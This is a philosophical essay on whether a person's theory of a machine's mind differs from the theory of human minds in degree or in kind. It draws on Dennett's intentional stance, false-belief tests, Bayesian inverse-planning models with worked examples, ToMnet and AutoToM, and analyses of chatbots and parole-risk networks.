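# Whether a theory of machine mind differs from the theory of human mind in degree or in kind

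## How people read minds, and what a theory of machine mind would be

Theory of mind is the set of assumptions, or the capacity, that someone uses to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to another agent in order to predict and explain what it does. Philosophers call this attribution mindreading. A theory of machine mind is a theory of mind about artificial agents, such as robots, chess programs and chatbots. It is an open question whether the assumptions people use for one another also work for machines with some adjustment, or whether machines require a different kind of assumption.

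The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) shows how mindreading is useful with the example of Steve, who wants a banana and has none at home. Anyone who knows what he wants, and knows that he believes the local grocery has bananas, can work out where he is heading and meet him there. If Steve were in an unfamiliar town and passed a shop window full of bananas, most people would predict that he would go in. They assume that his eyes work much as theirs do and that he can see through glass, that he believes what he has just seen, and that he will act on it because he still wants a banana.

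If a robot on the same pavement has an errand to buy a banana, the prediction takes the same form (it detects the bananas, it has the goal, it goes in), but every step now needs checking. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, imagine someone dealing with three robots on a busy street. One detects objects behind walls and vehicles, one cannot see through glass, and one has roughly human senses. The robot that cannot see through glass would miss the bananas behind the shop window and go past. The goal needs checking too. Steve would probably settle for an apple, but whether the robot would depends on how somebody specified the errand. A chatbot is even less like Steve, since it is not on the street at all. When a user asks it where to buy bananas, it has the text of the conversation, whatever its training left in it, and perhaps a search tool.

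### The false-belief test

The phrase "theory of mind" goes back to 1978, when the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has one. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched films of a trainer struggling with a problem, such as lighting a heater, and then chose among three photographs, one of which showed the solution. Lavelle, in *Mindreading and Social Cognition*, reports that Sarah chose correctly eleven times out of twelve when the film showed her favourite trainer, but only two out of eight when it showed the one she liked least. Three philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, replied that Sarah could have done this by thinking only about the heater, without considering what the trainer believed. More generally, as long as an agent's beliefs are true, predictions based on those beliefs are the same as predictions based on the facts, so nobody can tell which kind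 the predictor made.

When someone's belief is false, predicting what they will do from that belief gives a different answer than predicting from the facts. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test on this idea in 1983. A child watches a puppet called Maxi while his mother puts his chocolate in one cupboard. Maxi leaves, and his mother moves the chocolate to another cupboard. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look. A child who points to the first cupboard has predicted from Maxi's belief rather than from where the chocolate is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2025), no child between three and four answered correctly in the original experiment. Lavelle puts the change at around the fourth birthday for most children in Western Europe and North America, but the age varies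 elsewhere.

### Theory, simulation and mixtures of the two

The test shows that people can predict what someone will do from what that person believes, but not how they make the prediction. Two accounts have competed to explain this.

Theory-theory holds that people apply general knowledge of how mental states produce behaviour. This knowledge consists of everyday principles, such as the rule that seeing leads to knowing, which people need not be able to state. Lavelle compares them to grammar. An English speaker hears at once that "I am going to wash my hairs" is wrong, but usually cannot say which rule it breaks. Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Some posit an innate mental module that works largely independently of the person's other knowledge. Others think that children build the theory from evidence and revise it, much as scientists do. The disagreement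 has some bearing on how people understand machines. People who learned one theory from evidence could presumably learn another, but people who rely on an innate module might keep interpreting every agent as human, whatever they had read about robots.

Simulation theory holds that people work out what others are thinking by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation. To guess a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines being in her place, decides what he would do if he had the beliefs and goals he thinks she has, and attributes that decision to her. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he doesn't need a store of facts about how people's minds work, because he uses his own mind instead.

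What counts as a simulation has taken some working out. On one definition, a state in the predictor simulates a state in the target if three conditions hold:

- both are mental states;
- the predictor's state resembles the target's in some significant respect;
- the same type of cognitive mechanism produces both, with the target using it for its ordinary job and the predictor reusing it for another.

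So if Lisa sees a yellow banana and someone else visualises one, the visualiser's image simulates her experience because it resembles that experience and comes from reusing the visual system. Without the condition about mechanisms, someone who constructed the same image by reasoning from a detailed knowledge of vision would count as simulating, although she would be applying a theory. Without the condition about resemblance, someone who pictured the Golden Gate Bridge would count as simulating Lisa's view of a banana. A machine may not meet the condition about mechanisms, which is one reason to doubt that simulation works on machines.

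Pure versions of either account are less common than they were. In *Mindreading*, Otterski reports a standard objection to simulation theory, which is that the simulator needs the concepts of belief and desire to label the outcome as one or the other. Having those concepts means knowing something about how beliefs and desires relate, which looks a lot like a theory. Many simulation theorists have therefore moved to hybrid accounts, which combine theory and simulation. Hybrids haven't clearly won, because much of the field has moved on to a different argument. Since the mid-2000s, pluralists have pointed out that people often predict one another without attributing any mental state, relying instead on character, habit, social role, or rules such as those for queueing at a bus stop.

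The word *theory* in "theory of machine mind" covers general principles, simulations, and any mixture of the two that a person relies on to predict a machine, so using the word doesn't require taking sides in this debate.

### One chess computer, three stances

Theory-theory and simulation theory describe what goes on in the predictor. Dennett gave the best-known account of what the predictor assumes about the thing being predicted, and he developed it using a machine as his example. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move, and distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

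From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the effects of each input through the circuits. This always works in principle, but in practice there are too many variables for anyone to track. People therefore keep the physical stance for breakdowns, where a single condition, such as a loss of power or flood water in the machine, determines the outcome. It is also the only stance from which a person can foresee a malfunction.

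A player who takes the design stance ignores the physics and predicts the computer's moves by following its program. The prediction assumes that each functional part will work as designed, so it fails if one breaks. Depending on the level of description, the parts may be strategy-generators, multipliers and dividers, or transistors. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

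A player who takes the intentional stance asks what the most rational move would be, given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules of chess, and the information the computer has about the position, and predicts that move. This stance adds to the design stance the assumption that the design is good, so it fails where the program has a weakness. It also fails if the player cannot find the best move. Someone who plays much worse than the program will not guess its moves, but can still use the same assumption to predict reliably that the program will win. Dennett (1981) observed in *True Believers* that even a partial answer is useful, because a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering.

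The later essay also explains how to fill in the beliefs and desires. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, assumes it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and works out what such an agent would do. The beliefs it ought to have are mostly the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate as mistakes turn up. This method immediately gives the shop as the answer for Steve, but it gives the right answer for the robot that cannot see through glass only if the predictor knows what the robot could have learned from its experience.

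With people, animals and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that no other practical method would. Dennett uses this to answer the objection that the recipe works on anything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He replies that attributing these beliefs to the lectern predicts nothing new, since everyone already knew it would stay put and the beliefs were chosen to fit. This gives a usable standard for machines in general, which is that attributing a belief to one is worthwhile if it improves the prediction.

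### Theories about machines and theories held by machines

"Theory of machine mind" is easy to confuse with "machine theory of mind", which means a machine's own ability to model other agents. For example, Maia, a chess system trained on human games, correctly predicts a human player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options. van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, count this as a substitute for theory of mind, since Maia doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. Maia is still a machine predicting a person, whereas in Dennett's chess example a person predicts a machine.

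Most of the recent literature on theory of mind and large language models (neural networks trained on text to continue it) is about the models' own ability to read minds. Researchers give a model stories of the Maxi type and score its answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as of 2025 the models sometimes matched people but often did worse when researchers made the stories more complicated or changed the format. These scores do not measure how well people understand the models, but they can improve that understanding. Someone who expected one of these models to handle a reworded story as well as the original, as a human who understood the original would, would often have been wrong. A good theory of machine mind would have included the models' sensitivity to such changes.

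van der Meulen and colleagues argue that people who work with AI systems need what they call a "theory of AI mind", a grasp of how the particular system perceives, reasons and acts. The alternative they consider is to build systems so human-like that people can use what they already know about people. They think that far harder, because it would require a thorough understanding of how to emulate the human brain.

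### Four questions about robots and minds

Research on how people understand robots has confused several questions, four of which Thellman and Ziemke separate. The intentional stance question is whether attributing a robot's behaviour to mental states helps people predict it. The reality question is whether robots have minds. The belief question is whether people think that robots have minds. The attribution question is which mental states people ascribe to robots, and experiments have given conflicting answers to it. One brain-imaging study from 2012 confused the belief question with the intentional stance question. It concluded that its participants had not taken the intentional stance toward a robot, on the ground that the experimenters had led them to believe that it had no intentions. But people often ascribe mental states to things they believe to be mindless. Adults who watch Donald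 Duck chase two chipmunks that are stealing his popcorn understand that he is angry and wants it back, though they don't believe that he really has feelings.

Whether a theory of machine mind differs from the human one in degree or in kind depends on what it takes to predict machines well, so it falls under the intentional stance question. We can pursue that question while the reality question stays open. Dennett pointed out that someone who credits a chess computer with beliefs and someone who speaks only of its information store will do the same calculation and predict the same move. The prediction does depend on facts about the machine, such as what it can sense, what it retains, and what its makers built it to do, but we can establish those facts without deciding whether the machine has a mind.

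The two questions are less clearly independent in the other direction. Dennett came to hold that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, so on his view a good enough answer about prediction would also settle the question of reality. Thellman and Ziemke note that one can accept what he says about prediction and reject what he says about reality. Many people who readily predict a chess program's moves from its goals would take that position.

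The four questions also need different evidence. Asking people whether a robot knows things does not show whether attributing knowledge to it helps them. Thellman and Ziemke therefore require an experiment on usefulness to record what people predict the robot will do, and to give good reason to think that the prediction came from a specific mental state they attributed to it. The false-belief test meets both requirements. With a robot in Maxi's place, the participant has to work out what the robot could have registered while someone moved the chocolate, and a wrong answer would count against that person's theory of the robot. When Thellman and Ziemke wrote in 2019, very few studies of robots had measured predictions this way.

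## What makes two theories of mind differ in degree or in kind

Two people who try to predict the same robot's behaviour can differ in several ways. One may be right more often, they may disagree about how far the robot can see, or one may think the robot's behaviour depends on a factor the other has left out. Only some of these differences bear on whether machines need a different kind of theory.

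### Four things that can differ

A theory that someone uses on machines could differ from the one they use on people in any of the following:

- how often its predictions come true;
- its values, such as how far the agent can see, what it wants and how often it makes mistakes;
- its variables and the causal links between them, such as whether it includes beliefs and whether what an agent sees affects them;
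- the mental process by which the predictor applies it.

Two theories of mind differ in degree when their values differ, and in kind when their variables or links differ in a way that no choice of values could make up for. Accuracy and mental process can each change while the theory stays the same, though such changes are easy to confuse with differences in degree or kind.

Poor predictions about machines don't prove that people need a new theory. Someone who knows that a friend picks between two cafés more or less at random will still be wrong half the time about where the friend is having lunch, even though their theory isn't missing anything that would help.

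Theories with different variables can also be equally accurate, at least for a while. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, describe a theory whose user can get many false-belief tasks right without representing beliefs as such. The user can predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate by tracking where he last came across it. The minimal theory should fail on questions of identity. Unlike a full theory of belief, it cannot represent Maxi's mistake if he doesn't realise that the parcel he saw in the hall is the present he later saw in the kitchen.

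The mental process can also vary independently of the theory. A child who imagines being in Maxi's place and a child who applies the rule that people look where they last saw things will both point to the first cupboard. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) claim that people's conclusions about an agent's beliefs depend on their conclusions about its desires, and vice versa, but they do not claim to know how people reach those conclusions. An observer might consider every combination of beliefs and desires at once, or alternate between revising one and revising the other. Likewise, if someone finds that imagining herself as a robot doesn't work and reasons explicitly about its beliefs and goals instead, she has changed the process but kept the theory.

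### The formal model of mindreading

Separating values from variables is easier when the theory is written as a formula. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people read minds by working backwards, from an action to the mental states that would have led a reasonably rational agent to choose it. In the standard version of this idea, the observer assumes that the agent chooses as follows:

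P(a | b, d) = exp(β × V(a; b, d)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′; b, d))

Here *a* is an action, such as opening a box. The agent's beliefs, *b*, are the probabilities it gives to each possible state of the world, and its desires, *d*, are the values it places on each outcome. P(a | b, d) is the probability that an agent with those beliefs and desires does *a*. V(a; b, d) is the expected value of *a*. The observer calculates it by multiplying the action's value to the agent in each possible state of the world by the probability the agent gives that state, then adding the results. The exponential function, exp, turns any number into a positive one. Σ means adding the terms for every available action, *a′*, and dividing by this total makes the probabilities sum to 1.

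The remaining symbol, β, measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large, it chooses the best action almost every time. Some papers count costs instead of values and so put a minus sign before β, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that the formula covers mistakes without a pattern but leaves out other ways of being imperfectly rational.

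To infer mental states from behaviour, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

P(b, d) is the probability the observer gave each combination of beliefs and desires before seeing the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer does the multiplication for every combination and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The observer repeats this after each action, starting from the latest probabilities. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies this to cartoon characters, starting with equal probabilities for all their possible goals and revising them after every move.

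The 2017 model adds steps before the action. The agent's surroundings determine what it sees, and what it sees combines with its earlier beliefs to produce its current ones. Baker and colleagues compared the model with the judgments of 16 people who watched a triangle, standing for a hungry student, move around a map of a campus with parking spaces for two food trucks. In one scenario, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected the Mexican truck to be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model produced the same inferences. Across 73 scenarios, its output correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

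The researchers then removed false beliefs from the model, so that the student always knew where every truck was, and fitted β again. The best value rose from 2.5 to 9, but the correlation with people's judgements about his beliefs still fell to roughly zero, so changing a value could not make up for the missing variable. These figures describe how people think about a triangle in scenes that the researchers selected because they had a rational interpretation. They are good evidence that the human theory contains beliefs that can be false, but they don't measure how well that theory predicts a real agent.

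### A parcel behind a screen

The false-belief test can be turned into a small calculation. Someone puts a parcel in box A while an agent watches, then moves it to box B behind a screen. The agent wants the parcel. Finding it is worth 1 to the agent and finding an empty box is worth 0. Suppose that the agent gives probability 0.9 to the parcel still being in A. Opening A then has an expected value of 0.9 and opening B one of 0.1. If β is 5, the probability that it opens A is

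exp(4.5) / (exp(4.5) + exp(0.5)) ≈ 90.0 / 91.7 ≈ 0.98

If the agent is instead a robot whose sensor works through the screen, it has registered the move and gives A a probability of only 0.1. The two expected values swap, and the probability that the robot opens A falls to about 0.02. An observer who assumed that the robot's senses were like a person's, and so predicted that it would open A, would be wrong about 98 times in 100.

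That is a very large error, but the observer can correct it by changing one value from 0.9 to 0.1, to reflect that this robot's sensor works through screens. The robot still wants the parcel, still acts on what it believes and is still as reliable as before. The difference is therefore one of degree, although the two predictions are opposites. People do misjudge what real robots can perceive, but on this definition such misjudgements, however bad, don't require a new kind of theory.

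### An agent that responds to wording

Suppose instead that the agent's choice depends on how a request is worded. It opens A with probability 0.98 when a person says "fetch the parcel", and B with probability 0.98 when the person says "get the parcel". Each wording comes up half the time, and everything else is the same.

An observer whose theory contains beliefs, desires and β, but not the wording, has to make the same prediction for "fetch" and "get". The best single prediction is 0.5 for each box. If the observer sets the agent's belief in A at 0.9, the prediction will be very good for "fetch" and almost always wrong for "get". Changing β doesn't help, because lowering it moves the prediction towards 0.5, and raising it makes the observer more confident in both cases, including "get", where the prediction is almost always wrong.

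We can score each prediction by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened. Scores are in nats, and lower is better. Someone who always says 0.5 scores about 0.69 per choice. Someone who knows that the wording matters, and gives 0.98 to the expected box each time, scores about 0.02 on most choices and about 4 on the rare exceptions, which averages 0.09. The observer who sticks with a belief of 0.9 does worse than either, averaging about 2. No fixed set of values can lower the average from 0.69 to 0.09. The observer has to add a variable for the wording, so the difference is one of kind.

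Developmental psychology has an example of the same situation. *Intuitive Theories of Mind* (Goodman, Baker and colleagues, 2006) describes two theories that a child might use in a false-belief test where someone moves Sally's toy from a basket to a box while she is out. In the simpler theory, Sally's belief always matches where the toy is. In the richer theory, her belief also depends on whether she could see the move, and there is some chance that it changes for another reason, such as her sister telling her. The child can adjust one value in the simpler theory, the chance that Sally wants something other than the toy. But even if the child raises that chance to 1, Sally chooses at random, so the theory gives at most a 0.5 probability that she looks in the basket.

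The richer theory has an additional adjustable number, so it could have fitted more outcomes, and fitting the ones that occurred counts less in its favor in a Bayesian comparison. In the simulation by Goodman and colleagues, each batch of 27 experiences included only one in which someone acted on a false belief. The simpler theory was ahead at first, and the richer one overtook it as the batches accumulated. Goodman and colleagues also tested 45 children aged three and four. Ten changed their prediction between two stories, always after an outcome that had surprised them, and none moved from the richer theory to the simpler one. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that ordinary children replace one theory of mind with another of a different kind when the evidence builds up.

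Evidence would build up much faster for someone dealing with the parcel agent. With an advantage of 0.60 nats per choice, the theory that includes the wording would typically be favoured by about 400 to 1 after ten choices, before any penalty for its complexity. One odd choice would not be enough, since even a reliable agent with β = 5 sometimes opens the wrong box.

### Values that carry over

The observer could avoid adding the variable by saying that the agent believes the parcel is in A when someone says "fetch" and in B when someone says "get". With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, and everything else unchanged, the formula gives exactly the right probabilities. The human theory then seems to need only a change of values.

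But this would work for almost any behaviour. If β = 5 and the observer can choose which belief to attribute to the agent, the formula can produce any probability of opening A from below 0.01 to above 0.99. An observer who sets the belief after seeing the choice can therefore fit nearly any agent's behaviour without being able to predict it, as with Dennett's lectern. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses the standard that describing an agent as having beliefs and goals is useful insofar as its actions are roughly rational given them. But almost any action will meet that standard unless something other than the action itself determines what the beliefs are.

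So a difference counts as one of degree only if the observer can fix the values beforehand and they carry over to new tasks. Beliefs may still change from one occasion to the next, as long as they change by a fixed rule. If someone had said "get the parcel, which I've just moved", the agent's belief would have changed because of what it heard, and the human theory already links what people hear to what they believe. But that theory has no link from the choice of "get" over "fetch" to a belief about box B. An observer who says that the belief depends on the verb has added that link, whatever they call it.

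An observer can also use new tasks to find out what to add to the theory. If the agent believes, after hearing "get", that the parcel is in B, it should avoid B when asked to put a vase in an empty box. If it does avoid B, the observer only needs to add that the wording changes the agent's belief, and the rest of the human theory still works. If the agent opens B to look for the parcel but also treats B as empty, no belief about the parcel predicts both actions, so the wording must be affecting its choices in some other way.

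Even ordinary values take more than one task to identify. An agent with a belief of 0.6 and β = 20 opens A exactly as often as one with a belief of 0.9 and β = 5. But when they choose between two open boxes, one holding something worth 1 and the other something worth 0.9, the agent with β = 20 takes the better one about 88% of the time and the one with β = 5 about 62%.

In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues compared their model with a set of rules that produced ratings directly from a student's movements, without treating him as having a mind. With ten fitted weights, the rules matched people's judgements about his beliefs about as well as the full model did (correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). The rules needed 48 new weights for another experiment, in which participants inferred the locations of hidden food carts from the way someone searched for them. Even then, the rules correlated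 with people's answers at only 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the full model.

The criterion does not settle what the human theory contains. People's answers also shift somewhat with the wording of a question. If the theory that people use on one another already has a variable for sensitivity to wording, with a small value for most people, then the parcel agent has an unusually large value and differs in degree. Anyone who applies the criterion to current AI systems has to say first which version of the human theory they are comparing with.

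### ToMnet

All of these models start from variables that a researcher chose. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind tried letting a neural network learn its own way of describing agents. They trained the network, called ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of artificial agents, rather than people, moving around small grids with walls and coloured objects.

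ToMnet was trained on a series of agents. For each one, it received some records of the agent's past behaviour and predicted what the agent would do on a new grid. One part of the network condensed the past behaviour into a list of numbers, called the character embedding. Another part condensed what the agent had done so far on the current grid into an estimate of its present mental state. A third part used both to make the prediction. The network's learned weights were the same for every agent and amounted to a prior, a set of expectations about any agent of the kind it had trained on. Rabinowitz and colleagues called this prior the general theory of mind. The character embedding was the agent-specific theory, which updated those expectations for one individual.

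The researchers first tested ToMnet on agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed tendencies, and its predictions came close to the best mathematically possible. When agents had a favourite object, ToMnet needed only a single path to distinguish those that would go out of their way for it from those that took whatever was nearest. The researchers then trained three types of neural network as agents: some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. After training on 120 of these, ToMnet correctly predicted the typical behaviour of each type among 120 new agents, without any labels. For example, it predicted that blind agents would continue until they hit a wall. It also divided the agents without memory into those that followed walls on the left and those that followed them on the right, a difference the researchers hadn't known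 about.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also gave ToMnet a version of the false-belief test. An agent saw its favourite object but had to go somewhere else before returning for it, and meanwhile the objects sometimes swapped places. When the swap happened out of the agent's sight, the agent still headed back to the old location. ToMnet received the whole grid as input and predicted this pattern, even when its training had included no swaps. It was less accurate about how far the agents could see, and overestimated how much distant swaps affected them.

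ToMnet represents each agent as a point in one embedding space, and the same network turns any point into predictions. When the researchers limited how much information the embedding could carry, two of its numbers came to represent the agent's type and two others the agent's favourite object. A blind agent and a sighted one therefore differ only in their position in this space. To represent the same difference in the food-truck model, someone would have to cut the link between the agent's surroundings and its beliefs.

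This suggests that a general enough theory can turn a difference in kind into one of degree. I think the distinction is still meaningful, because the question about machines is whether the theory of *human* mind covers them.

ToMnet's results with random agents show what happens when a theory is applied to agents outside the space it covers. A network trained only on very predictable agents did worse on erratic ones, and it could handle both only after it was trained on both.

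The experiments were also far simpler than most situations in which people predict machines. ToMnet could observe the whole grid, and its training agents came from a few known types. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an objection from Jara-Ettinger, who co-wrote the food-truck study, that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning that way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. People evidently don't acquire their theory of one another this way, and they are unlikely to acquire a theory of machines this way either.

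Mao and colleagues describe two later systems, both from 2020. CogToM replaced the neural network with a model of how people decide from remembered experiences, and ToMnet+ learned agents' social preferences. Other researchers have returned to representing beliefs and goals explicitly. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), for example, scales up the Bayesian method for longer sequences of actions. Researchers still have no agreed account of what they are building. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) complains that they have generally picked a technique before defining the problem, and he offers his own definition.

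*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the successor that bears most directly on differences in kind, because it can change its own variables. It uses a large language model to propose a small set of mental variables for each story and to estimate the probabilities that connect them. If the answer remains uncertain, the system adds another variable, such as a belief, and keeps it if the gain in certainty exceeds a fixed penalty per variable. On five sets of test questions, it averaged 81% correct, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it was built on, used alone, and 83% for models whose variables the researchers had chosen by hand.

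AutoToM would still have difficulty with the parcel agent. It chooses variables from a list that covers goals, beliefs, observations and what one agent thinks about another. Zhang and colleagues took this list from models of human decision-making so that the results could explain human behaviour, and it does not include the wording of a request. The system also keeps variables because they make its answer more certain, without checking whether the same values predict what the agent does in a new task.

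## The argument that machines are harder to predict only in degree

If machines differ from people only in degree, a list of human variables like the one in AutoToM is enough for machines too, and the work lies in finding the right values. The case for this view combines claims that different authors have made separately:

1. People predict one another imperfectly, and they do worse the more they differ.
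2. Machines differ from people along dimensions on which people and animals already differ from one another, only further.
3. Errors of prediction grow with this distance and shrink as the predictor observes more.

Therefore the limits on predicting machines are quantitative.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that machines vary along the same dimensions as people and animals. If a machine's behaviour depends on something that doesn't vary among people or animals, someone using the human theory has no value to adjust, and more observation won't help.

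### How well people read one another

The false-belief test makes mindreading look more exact than it is. Almost everyone over the age of five says that Maxi will look for his chocolate where he left it. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) points out that the story doesn't strictly imply this. Maxi might know that his mother prefers to keep food in the other cupboard, or have an agreement with her about it. He might even believe that the chocolate is in the first cupboard every day except Thursdays, and no finite number of observations could rule out every belief of that sort. People agree about Maxi because they make the same background assumptions, which they have learned from dealing with one another.

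People who make different assumptions give different answers. In one study that Apperly and colleagues describe, people looked at a picture of a man with his daughter and chose the best description of his state of mind. With no other information, 60% of 20 young adults said he was focused on what she was saying. Adults in their fifties more often thought he was annoyed by her attitude. When the researchers told other young adults that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80% said he was worried about the news he had to give.

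A larger study measured the effect of similarity directly. Young adults helped to write stories about social situations that mattered to them, and they, rather than the researchers, decided which interpretation was correct. The 2,612 adolescent and adult participants did better on a story when they resembled its writer in demographic characteristics and in traits such as those associated with autism. Similarity affected the best mindreaders least, which suggests that people can learn to allow for differences. The study measured agreement with a writer about a story, so it is only indirect evidence about predicting what people will do.

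Apperly and colleagues would resist treating such scores as measures of accuracy. They hold that an interpretation is correct, roughly, if a group of people would settle on it after enough discussion, which makes it harder to say how far someone's reading of another mind is from the truth. But the argument about machines requires only that predictions of behaviour can be checked independently, and they can, because Maxi eventually opens one cupboard or the other.

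*Empathy, Like-mindedness, and Autism* (Dinishak, 2023) explains that similarity matters on both of the main accounts of mindreading. Its role is clearest in simulation, where the predictor has to set aside her own beliefs and desires that the other person lacks and add the ones that only he has. An adult predicting a teenager, for example, has to remember that his friends' opinions may matter more to him than his parents' advice. A predictor who has to make more of these adjustments has more chances to get one wrong.

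Those adjustments all change values, and Dinishak argues that autism may involve differences that such changes cannot account for. She cites a man called Matt, who as a child was terrified in a car wash because the brushes sounded to him like machine-gun fire. Other autistic people notice sounds that most people cannot hear, or have to look to check whether they have raised their hands. Dinishak doubts that someone without autism could correct for a lifetime of such differences by adding and removing individual beliefs and desires. She presents this as a possibility, stresses that autism varies greatly, and leaves open whether methods other than simulation would work.

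In Matt's case another method seems to work. Once he has explained what the brushes sounded like, anyone can understand why he was terrified and predict that he won't want to go back, even if they can't imagine hearing the sound as he did. In the formal model, the car wash simply has a much lower value for him than for most people. Some autistic people report that they flap their hands because it helps them locate their bodies in space. Observers who know this can make sense of the movement by attributing a desire that most people never have reason to form, while those who don't know it often take the movement for a meaningless symptom.

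If Dinishak is right that some cases resist even this kind of repair, then two people can differ in kind, and not only in degree, by the definition used here. The line between differences in degree and differences in kind would then not match the line between people and machines.

### Dimensions that people, animals and machines share

Dennett applied the intentional stance to everything from mammals to clams and thermostats. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) explains how the attributions become richer from simple systems to complex ones. A thermostat can be treated as wanting to maintain a certain state and acting when it believes that the state is wrong. But it cannot distinguish rooms or boilers from anything else, so at most it should be credited with the belief that something is too something. A thirsty animal that can see a pool can be credited with a desire to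 drink and a belief about where the water is, and a chess computer with detailed beliefs about the position. Dennett thought that any point on this scale chosen as the start of real belief would be arbitrary. Machines are also spread along the scale rather than grouped at the opposite end from people, since most animals fall between the thermostat and the chess computer.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, likewise treat the capacity for thought as a continuum. They recommend that researchers report how confident a language model was in a wrong answer, for instance, instead of only marking it as a failure. They also give a reason for caution about shared scales. In one version of the false-belief test, a child finds a pencil in a sweet box and has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside would expect to find. For the child, the difficulty is to keep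 her own belief apart from her friend's. A language model might reach the same answer through relations between the words of the question and the words of the answer. If so, the child and the model have the same score for different reasons, and someone who used the score to predict both of them would go wrong as soon as a new task separated those reasons.

Frankish tested the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. He asked it where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, and where Sally should go to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. All the answers fitted the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, together with ordinary knowledge about weddings. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing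 that belief to the chatbot. With it, he thinks, an observer can predict the gist of the answers but not the exact words, which is about as much as an observer can predict of a person's answers.

This value carries over from one task to others, as a difference in degree requires, though not perfectly. In another trial, the chatbot said that Balzac was married in Paris. People misremember too, but someone who has just answered several questions about a wedding in Berdychiv rarely places it in Paris the next time it comes up. The test was also informal, and nobody recorded predictions in advance.

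Frankish finds a much larger difference in desires. People speak because they want to inform, persuade or comfort someone, and these wants come from their needs as living, social creatures. A language model has no such needs, so he attributes only one basic desire to it, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to give a reply that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He prefers this to attributing a desire to predict the next word, which is what developers train the models to do, because an observer would then have to attribute very detailed beliefs about sequences of words to the model, and would save no effort compared with the design stance. He describes the models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

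The formal model can represent a chatbot with one desire and a person with many by using different values, even though this sounds like a difference in kind. For the chatbot, the observer gives a high value to cooperative replies and zero to everything else. Frankish himself suggests that the desire to play the chat game might predict people just as well if we considered only what they say. We attribute more desires to people because of everything else they do. By the same reasoning, we may need to attribute more than one desire to a language model that also runs code or sends messages on someone's behalf, so his conclusion about chatbots may not hold for it.

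### Explaining a parole decision

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends belief-desire explanation even for systems that do not converse, such as neural networks that score prisoners for the risk that they will reoffend. He starts from the premise that in these networks, as in people, so many processes interact at once that nobody can follow the steps from input to decision. Yet people rarely demand more than beliefs and desires when human officials explain their decisions. When a council bans tall buildings, for example, it is enough to know that the councillors wanted to preserve the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary to do so. If a machine takes over an official's job, Zerilli argues, the same kind of explanation should usually be enough for judging its decisions. The explanation has to be short enough to understand and let people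 predict what the system would decide in other cases.

For a parole network, the beliefs fall into two groups. Facts about the prisoner, such as age and number of arrests, play the part of beliefs about this case. Generalisations that the network learned in training play the part of standing beliefs. Suppose that the network rates prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, and that it otherwise looks only for a long record or bad behaviour in prison. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old as low-risk after a first offence that scores 7. Real systems can be almost this simple to predict. One American risk tool used 137 variables, but researchers found that they could predict its scores from age and number of previous convictions. (That tool probably isn't a neural network.)

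The only desire Zerilli attributes to the network is to assign risk scores, and he admits that this desire is trivial. A human parole officer may privately want to free a particular prisoner, and his decisions will be puzzling until someone discovers this motive. In that respect the network is easier to predict than the officer.

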